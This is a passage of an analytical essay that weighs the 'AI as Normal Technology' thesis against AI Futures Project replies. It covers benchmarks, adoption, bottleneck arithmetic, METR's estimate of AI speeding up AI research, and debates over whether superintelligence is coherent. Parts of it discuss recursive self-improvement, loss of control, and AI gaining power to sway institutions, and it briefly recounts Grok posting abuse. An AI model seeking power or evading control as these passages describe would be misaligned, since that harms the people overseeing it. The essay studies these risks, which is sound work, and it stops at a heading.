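The problem is worst for the most valuable work. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to grade because each request has a correct answer. Court filings have no answer key because good lawyers can disagree about strategy, but automating them would change the profession far more. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work. They recommend building the product and testing it with professionals in realistic conditions. Such studies generally found modest benefits, mostly from helping people rather than replacing them. However, some occupations, such as translators and copywriters, had already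 lost many jobs.

Forecasts can have the same flaw. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave a 95% chance of reaching it by 2040. Because that forecast is about exam performance, it would be little help to a law firm deciding how many people to hire.

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues restated the point for much stronger AI. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved quickly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with better models, which is worthwhile because such results go out of date within months.

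### Hospitals, surveys and factories

Most of the evidence in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that adoption and diffusion are slow predates 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most ran on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and none used a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this delay to safety, because it is harder to predict how a complex model will fail.

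Epic, a medical records software company, built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in the tests the model relied partly on information that would come too late for a useful prediction.

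The sepsis tool is stronger evidence that institutions should be cautious than that they are cautious, since hospitals put it into use and its faults were discovered there. A safety limit slows adoption only if someone finds the problem beforehand and has the authority to block the tool's use.

Outside high-stakes work, Narayanan and Kapoor look at how much people use AI. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Most used it only occasionally, so it was involved in 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, and the researchers estimated that it raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Depending on the measure, generative AI may have spread faster than the personal computer or much more slowly. PCs had reached 20% of adults after three years, but they were expensive, while chatbots were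 free to try, and PC owners may have used their machines for many more hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the last stage, diffusion, with the economic historian Paul David's study of electrification. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos were, in David's phrase, "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. Workers gained more autonomy, and owners had to change how they hired and trained them. Nobody could have planned these changes in advance, so each industry worked them out by experiment.

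Electrification illustrates why a useful technology can take decades to deliver its benefits, but we can't use it to predict how long AI will take. Factory owners who reorganised around electricity often needed a different building. Much office work, by contrast, already happens on computers, and a firm can try a new division of labour without altering its building. But there is far more regulation now than when factories electrified.

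### Can a general tool skip the stages?

In the AI Futures Project reply, Scott Alexander argues that the evidence from hospitals describes an older kind of AI. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire specialists to install the software and train its doctors. A chatbot needs none of this, he says, because any doctor can type in a treatment plan and ask what is missing. Alexander, who is a doctor, says he and a growing number of his colleagues do this, and he cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He argues that because general AI is humanlike in some ways, people can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, and that they often do so against company policy.

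Alexander also argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. After an update in July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. xAI took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. He suggests that a world of cautious institutions would have reacted differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe their notes. Only about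 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

The two figures for doctors, 76% and 12%, are too far apart to describe the same behaviour. The surveys probably asked different questions of different doctors, and neither figure shows how often a chatbot changed a treatment, so neither supports a strong conclusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. This supports their view that products matter, because most people got little use from the capability until OpenAI packaged it better. But it also shows that an adoption lag can disappear almost overnight, without millions of people slowly changing their habits, so the example is more awkward for them than they seem to notice.

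People who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while prices fell and connections improved. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that each new AI capability now reaches everyone at once, and that not using it has become an active choice. They think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, while making it feel dramatically faster. Vinsel likewise finds that most people take up a technology only slowly, once its usefulness is obvious and well understood.

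Alexander is right that, with a general chatbot, a new model can become a product within hours and an employee can adopt it without asking anyone. Diffusion is still a separate stage, because a doctor's private question to ChatGPT does not change how the hospital divides up work, who is liable for a mistake or how many doctors it employs. But AI can have some effects without diffusion. Alexander mentions press reports that AI may have helped to set the American tariffs announced in April 2025, though the government denies this. If a single conversation can shape a decision of that size, statistics on hours of use and productivity will not capture that influence.

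### Forty-one per cent of projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests the gap between capability and application better than the bar exam does. It uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already been paid for the work. The projects include architecture, animation, product design and data analysis, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the original brief and files. Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

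In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators judged 46% of the agents' submissions to be poor quality and 36% incomplete. Some failures were basic, such as an eight-second video delivered to a client who had asked for eight minutes. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both the company's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

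Use at work has grown more gradually. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect on their operating profit, a share no higher than before. In *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life".

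This contrast supports the claim that capability and use can change at different rates. But the figures are not directly comparable, because the Remote Labor Index counts projects that AI can complete, while the surveys count people and firms that use AI for any purpose. Gallup and McKinsey collected their answers before Fable 5.2 came out, so their surveys cannot show how employers will respond to it.

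The index gives less support to the claim that innovation must be slow. In 2025, agents did well on exams but failed nearly every real project. Much of that gap turned out to be a lack of capability, though a supporter of the thesis could have seen it at the time as a lasting gap between capability and application. The jump to 41.3% came from a general-purpose model and didn't first require decades of building separate products for architects, animators and analysts.

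Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects from the index if they required talking to the client or working in a team, and every brief already contains the information needed to finish the job. In terms of the software sandwich, a person has made the decisions before the agent starts. Even a score of 100% would therefore not show whether AI could find out what a client wants or take responsibility for the result.

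Mazeika and colleagues contrast AI with electronic calculators, which replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do those people's next jobs. They argue that an AI general enough to do all of today's remote work could probably also learn new jobs as they appear. This directly challenges Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to keep moving to tasks that AI cannot yet do. If their thesis is right, employers will keep reorganising gradually even as scores on the index approach 100%. If many employers hand over whole projects to AI within a year or two of such a score, the speed limits on diffusion were much weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

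## Why the thesis says effects depend on deployment

Nobody yet knows how employers would respond to an AI that could complete every project on the Remote Labor Index, but Narayanan and Kapoor have a general reason to expect a gradual response. In their September 2025 restatement, they argue that many steps separate a gain in AI capability from its effects on society, and they add two claims. The first is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so people can shape the effects during deployment and need not worry so much about how fast capabilities grow. The second is that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so even an AI that improves itself cannot remove them.

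Farming illustrates these claims. OpenAI engineers work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about applying pesticide. Whether the dose a model recommends is right or wrong, it has no effect until a farmer sprays a field accordingly. The farmer, the manufacturer and the regulator can all intervene before then. Even if the model rewrote its own code overnight and became twice as capable, the results of its advice would not be known until the harvest.

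The case against an intelligence explosion depends on the claim about outside limits. I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would be enough to start one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better design would not remove the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI, which is why they gave recursive self-improvement little space in April 2025.

They write that many of the limits "are (and should be)" external, which mixes a fact with a recommendation. Some external limits are physical, such as the season it takes to grow crops or the years it takes for a drug's long-term side effects to appear. Others, such as a licence or a rule that a doctor must sign each prescription, last only as long as people keep them. An AI cannot remove a licensing rule by redesigning itself, but it might persuade people to repeal one.

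### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose AI speeds up only part of a process. If that part takes up a share *s* of the total time and AI makes it *k* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The term 1 − *s* is the time that AI does not affect, and *s*/*k* is the time the rest takes after AI speeds it up.

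For example, if AI can speed up two weeks of a ten-week project, *s* is 0.2. If AI does that part ten times faster, the project takes 8.2 weeks, a gain of about 1.22. Even if AI does it instantly, the project still takes eight weeks, so the gain can't exceed 1.25 unless the other eight weeks of work also get shorter.

Narayanan and Kapoor have repeatedly found that AI helps with parts of a job that are unlikely to be the bottleneck, because earlier technology has already sped those parts up. The remaining bottleneck is often regulation or another outside constraint. In law and scientific research, competition can also use up the gains. When both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents faster, for example, both may draft more.

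Software development gives a rough check on the formula. The GitHub developers wrote eight times as much code but made only 30% more releases. That would fit the formula if writing code took up about 26% of their work, which is within the range that earlier studies found. The check is only rough because writing eight times as much code is not the same as coding eight times faster.

The result changes completely if AI can also shorten the rest of the work. In the table, AI's original share is still 20%.

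| Speed-up of the other 80% | Gain if AI's share is ten times faster | Gain if AI's share is instant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 2 times | 2.38 | 2.5 |
| 5 times | 5.56 | 6.25 |
| 10 times | 10 | 12.5 |

Doubling the speed of the slow part saves more time than making the fast part instant. The formula therefore supports the thesis only where AI cannot speed up the slow part, and it cannot be used to identify those cases. It also assumes a fixed amount of work, but a firm that can produce designs almost for free might try fifty instead of five and end up with a much better product in the same eight weeks.

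### Where the outside limits are weak

In its reply to the essay, the AI Futures Project looks for adopters that face few barriers to using new AI capabilities. Its main example is AI companies, which face little regulation, have staff who are unusually good at using AI, and have no particular obstacle to using their latest models immediately. The other adopters that matter in *AI 2027* are governments and armed forces. Alexander cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. He also notes that the American defence department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, a step that the scenario had placed in late 2026.

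The companies do use their own products heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that using a model for research inside a company is itself a form of deployment. That is true, but it weakens the reassurance they draw from deployment. Doctors, patients, regulators and courts all have some say when a hospital adopts an AI system, but few people outside an AI company may know when it uses an unreleased model to help develop the next one.

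The AI Futures Project also expects that a company with superintelligent AI could use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This is a good objection where the limits are legal, because governments already waive rules for industries that lobby well, and no physical limit prevents them from issuing a building permit in a week. The objection is much weaker against physical limits, although AI could reduce some of those indirectly by finding ways to learn more from fewer experiments. It also assumes that research inside the companies will produce a superintelligence before outside limits slow that research down, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

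Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people can misuse AI without any institution adopting it, so they base their argument about misuse on the balance between attack and defence. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal uses a deceptive email to get into a company's network. AI might help the criminal search employees' social media profiles, choose a target and write the email. A model asked for a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect little from training models to refuse. They rely more on email filters, browser protections and staff training, which defenders have spent decades improving against human attackers.

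This position is hard to reconcile with the rest of the thesis. If hospitals and power companies adopt AI slowly, they will also adopt AI defences slowly, while attackers use each new model as soon as they can get it. The speed of capability growth then matters a great deal, because it determines how long defenders have to prepare. The problem is smaller where one company can protect many others, as an email provider does when it improves its spam filter, and worst where each organisation has to repair its own old equipment.

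### AI that speeds up AI research

By late 2026 there was direct evidence about the users with the fewest barriers to using AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, computing power, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain this. They tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

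The size of the effect is uncertain. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

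METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is the finding most relevant to the argument from outside limits. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind that finding.

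The public figures do reveal one bottleneck. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for overall progress to double:

- Progress depends on better algorithms and on training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast as before.
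- Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
- Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra arrives at about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside.

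On these figures, a tenfold speed-up in research labour only doubles overall progress, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that bottlenecks absorb much of the gain. But faster labour would keep adding to the speed-up. Before allowing for discoveries getting harder, research labour a hundred times faster would improve algorithms ten times as fast, ten being the square root of a hundred. In the earlier formula, with half the process fixed, even infinitely fast labour could only double the speed. Cotra's calculation has no such limit because it assumes researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power, for example by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If they can't, the acceleration will stall much sooner.

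### Can AI choose better experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), a benchmark, tests part of that assumption by measuring how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn call this experimental research taste, and distinguish it from skill at writing code and from choosing which problems are worth solving. The AI being tested could only describe experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried them out. The eight tasks included training language models and selecting their training data. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on a single H100, a chip widely used for training AI.

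Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If a model reached the expert's score in 20 hours of computing and the expert needed 40, the model's compute multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

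These results bear on whether computing power is a fixed outside limit on AI research. An AI that chooses experiments twice as well gets the same results from the same chip in half the time. This makes the chip shortage less important without producing more chips, and so shortens the slow part of the process in the bottleneck formula.

Other results from the benchmark point to slower progress. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' solutions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. A search of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs also found none. The human experts' solutions had no new components either, so the 40-hour task length may explain their absence as much as the limits of AI do.

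Real research is also messier than the benchmark's tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The benchmark also does not test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem. If that ability improves more slowly, it could become the new bottleneck.

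### What the acceleration means for the thesis

The METR assessment counts most heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 claim that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They saw many unsolved research problems and suspected that AI researchers might be particularly bad at finding new paradigms. Thirteen months later, AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration at a leading company. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. He notes that a naive extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement within about a year, and Cotra notes that one leads to superintelligence in about the same time.

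However, a doubled pace leads to a runaway loop only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries, and one year of data is not enough to establish that. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that automation would play a gradually increasing role in AI development, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. The evidence so far fits that prediction, but it fits the view of the AI Futures Project equally well, because the group expects growth to be continuous and very steep.

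The acceleration is weak evidence of how quickly AI will change the rest of the economy, because METR and TasteVal both measure research on AI. A company could double the pace of its research without shortening a drug trial. The immediate danger from Anthropic's models may also have remained small. METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, although METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

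The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to scepticism about superintelligence, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he argues that the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, and its results less powerful, than its proponents expect. They do not show that AI will develop in a different direction. The bottleneck argument fits this description, because it gives reasons to expect AI's effects to arrive later than its capabilities. But a twenty-year delay would call for very different preparations than a two-year one.

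Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved". They also think that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. Anyone who bases policy on their argument therefore has good reason to watch research inside AI companies as closely as the spread of AI outside them.

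## Whether superintelligence is a coherent concept

A naive extrapolation of the acceleration inside AI companies leads to superintelligence within about a year, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is any such thing to reach. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they object to a popular picture that arranges species along a line by intelligence and shows AI moving past humans as it improves itself. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

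1. Intelligence has no good definition, especially for comparing species, and nobody can measure it on a single scale.
2. What matters for AI's effects is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.
3. Human power has grown because of knowledge, tools and other technology, while human biology has changed very little.
4. The picture of AI rising past humans on one scale is therefore misleading.

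Premises 2 and 3 could be true even if premise 1 were false. Even if psychologists agreed on a perfect measure of intelligence, power might still matter more. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the third premise with climate change. Modern humans can alter the whole planet, so in a sense they are "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology, although the two groups' brains are much the same.

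In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". No definition can make it both, because nobody can show that a superintelligence is impossible without knowing what would count as one. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say which definitions have which fault, but the essay suggests that superintelligence is incoherent if it means a position on a universal scale of intelligence, and impossible if it means AI that is far more capable than people who have AI to help them.

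### One number for intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) poses a serious challenge to the first premise. It proposes measuring intelligence with a single number that would apply to a person, a dog or a computer program. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had already developed a mathematical theory of ideal AI. They drew on about 70 definitions by psychologists and AI researchers to define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and based their measure on that definition.

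To make this precise, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up from two coin tosses and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes strategy.

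Legg and Hutter's measure adds up how well the agent does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as the coin game or chess.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter require that this total never exceed 1.
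- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them. A long random string usually has no short program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the weighted rewards over all the environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate.
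- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all get the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but that would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

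The weights favor breadth. Suppose there were only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and one of 10. A mediocre generalist that earns half the possible reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.5 × 1/8, or about 0.06. A specialist that is perfect in the complex environment and useless in the simple one scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward.

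AIXI, a theoretical agent from Hutter's earlier work, is at the top of the scale. It always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given the same weights. Nobody knows where humans would rank. Legg and Hutter suggest that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the measure to tell when AI has passed humans.

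### Two faults in the measure

The first objection is that nobody can compute the score. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as a major limitation and attributes it to the halting problem, which is that no general method can determine whether a given program will ever finish running. Without such a method, nobody can reliably find the shortest program that describes an environment. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to work around the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and accepted that the original definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

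Legg and Hutter have a good answer, which is that a definition does not have to be a practical test. Mathematicians have a precise definition of a random sequence, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. People instead test for randomness by checking for many particular patterns. A test of universal intelligence could similarly use a sample of environments and a computable substitute for K.

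The second objection is more serious. The length of a program depends on the computer it runs on, so K depends on the choice of computer, or "reference machine". This hardly matters when people use K to measure complexity, because a program for one machine will run on another with a translator, and the two values of K therefore differ by at most the translator's length. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, K is in the exponent, so a translator of only 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

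Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They also proved that AIXI scores almost zero on some machine. That machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to "hell", with no reward ever again, and every other first move leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever. The paper concludes that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

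Nobody has found a principled way to exclude these contrived machines by choosing a natural one. Leike and Hutter consider requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

Even with an unobjectionable machine, the weighting heavily favors simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that don't.

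Legg and Hutter therefore refute the strongest version of the first premise, since they define intelligence precisely and for any species. But the score they assign depends on a choice that their theory doesn't settle. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is no agreed scale on which to plot a mouse, a person and an AI system, and certainly none on which the distances between them are meaningful. This is a problem for Chalmers's third step, in which AI ends up as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

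### Comparing without a scale

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not need a single scale. It requires only that an intellect greatly outperform humans in virtually all domains of interest, so people can compare scores one domain at a time. Suppose that two AI systems and a human take the same three tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Second AI | 9 | 8 | 6 |
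| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Ranking the first AI against the human requires deciding how much each test matters. If all three tests count equally, the AI wins with an average of 6.3 to the human's 5. If the third test counts for 80% of the total and the others for 10% each, the AI scores 3.3 and loses. The second AI beats the human on every test, so it wins however the tests are weighted.

The blogger oliviahelens (2026), in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes the same point more bluntly by noting that the reader is smarter than a mouse. Minds can be ranked even though intelligence has many dimensions, and a system's scores on different dimensions may rise together.

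Leike and Hutter also proved that this approach has a limit. If the tests include every environment that a computer could simulate, any agent that beats another in some environments loses to it in others, so nobody could use this standard to rank a superintelligence above a human, or even a human above a mouse. This is because, for any two agents that behave differently at some point, someone can design an environment that runs normally until then, and afterwards rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes every other choice. The first agent wins there, even if it does badly everywhere else.

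So the comparison works only for a limited list of domains that people have to choose. Bostrom's definition limits the list to domains "of interest" and allows a few exceptions with "virtually all." People could reasonably disagree about whether to include comforting a dying patient or raising a child, and an AI system could count as superintelligent on one list but not on another. The concept therefore has borderline cases, as "adult" and "rich" do, but it isn't incoherent.

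Scoring the domains is a harder problem, because a test may cover only a small part of a job, as the bar exam does. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public conversation with the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, Narayanan blames many overconfident forecasts about jobs on mistaking test performance for the ability to do the whole job. If the score for "medicine" came from a licensing exam, an AI system could get a 9 without being able to run a ward. But this is a measurement problem that better tests can reduce, and it gives no reason to think that the comparison itself is meaningless.

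### Supersized machines

Some of these arguments are much older than the essay, and so is the best-known joke about them. On April Fools' Day 2017, nine researchers published a mock proof that no machine will ever be larger than a human. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, give seven arguments, each of which parodies a case against machines more intelligent than people. Three of them resemble what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote eight years later:

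- "Human-level largeness" is meaningless. It might refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", and any machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others.
- Humans can already be any size. They can stand on a chair, put on a thick sweater or climb on each other's shoulders, and some have formed towers 12 metres high.
- A machine can never be larger than the same machine and a human together.

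A footnote concedes that lamp posts exceed humans in "narrow dimensions", much as an AI sceptic might concede that computers are better at chess.

Scott Alexander calls the parody his team's favourite response to the essay. In the AI Futures Project reply, he adds his own puzzles, such as whether a 40-foot snake six inches wide is larger than a person. He thinks such cases rarely matter and that anyone can confidently say a jumbo jet is larger than a human. He sees intelligence the same way. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew. If the world had only ever contained tree shrews, and Mozart were due to arrive in a few years, it would be useful to describe him as "more intelligent".

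The jumbo jet resembles the second AI in the table. It is longer, taller, wider and heavier than any person, so it is larger by any reasonable measure. The parody therefore shows that "nobody can make the comparison" doesn't follow from "there is no single measure". It doesn't refute the first premise, and it relies on a similar one, since size has no single correct measure either and people still compare sizes without difficulty.

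The second and third premises also survive. A prediction has to be coherent, but a coherent comparison can still reveal little about who will control whom. Whales are larger than people in every way that matters, yet people hunted several species almost to extinction. The parody and the tree shrew also can't show that AI will ever exceed humans in intelligence by as much as a jumbo jet exceeds them in size. We know the size of jumbo jets because engineers have built them and anyone can measure one.

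The concept's coherence is still worth establishing, because the charge of incoherence would settle the debate if it were true. Garfinkel and colleagues joke in another footnote that many academics who worry about supersized machines accept that none will arrive soon, but want to prepare anyway, for the same reason that people wear seat belts. That argument can hold if superintelligence is unlikely, but not if the concept is meaningless. Once the concept turns out to be merely vague, Narayanan and Kapoor need evidence that superintelligence is impossible, unlikely or controllable.

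### Is there a ceiling at the human level?

The claim that superintelligence is impossible rests on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks in which human limitations are so severe that AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess. In many other tasks, they think people are already close to the best possible performance.

In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander accepts that some tasks have a ceiling but sees no reason to put it at the human level. He argues that no such level exists, because people differ enormously and the best performers keep being surpassed by others who are better or have better equipment. He compares the essay's prediction to noticing that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must also be the speed of light. He adds that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nobody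 needed to be as good as possible at the things people now want to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Alexander has missed the third premise. They say they never thought biology fixed what people can do, and ask whether he thinks they would expect a time traveller from the savanna to predict elections. They argue that human ability depends on mastery of tools, including AI, and so will rise as AI improves.

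The reply is fair, but it changes which definition of superintelligence is being criticized. Most people take the word to mean AI that far outperforms humans, and there is already strong evidence that AI can do this in some fields. Oliviahelens gives the example of protein structure prediction. Human efforts had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Speed, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor explain AI's advantage in chess, does not explain that difference. AI has since solved famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

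The charge of incoherence holds only if AI is compared with people who use the same AI system. A biologist with AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures as well as AlphaFold does. But this comparison makes superintelligence impossible partly by definition, since any improvement in the AI also improves the performance of the people using it. It also does little to address worries about what AI systems might do when nobody is working alongside them.

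### Two arrows

"AI as Normal Technology" depends less on the claim that superintelligence is incoherent than its tone suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss "intelligence", then restate the fear of superintelligence without the word. In their restatement, AI's capabilities keep increasing, which may give AI systems more and more power, which may lead to a loss of control. They say it is irrelevant whether the capabilities are superhuman. Alexander doubts that the wider disagreement depends on the word, since both sides end up discussing dangerously capable AI.

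| Arrow | Superintelligence worldview | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| From capability to power | Very hard to block | People should block it here |
| From power to loss of control | Alignment has to block it | Alignment is a poor main defence |

People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep arbitrarily capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. They therefore try to ensure that powerful systems do not have goals that would harm people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI systems from becoming that powerful. The diagram covers only loss of control, not misuse.

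The first arrow is a useful idea because capability and power are different. Narayanan said on a podcast, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, that an AI system's power depends on its surroundings as well as on the system itself, and that people control those surroundings. For example, the best chess program has no power over a bank because nobody has connected it to one.

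Legg and Hutter's notation makes the distinction between intelligence and power clearer. V(π, μ) is how well agent π does in environment μ. Power is close to V for the agent's actual environment, including the money, permissions and allies it has there. Universal intelligence, Υ, is an average over all environments, so a lucky position in one of them counts for very little. A brilliant prisoner can have a high Υ but a low V in prison, and a dull king can have the reverse.

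### Does capability bring power?

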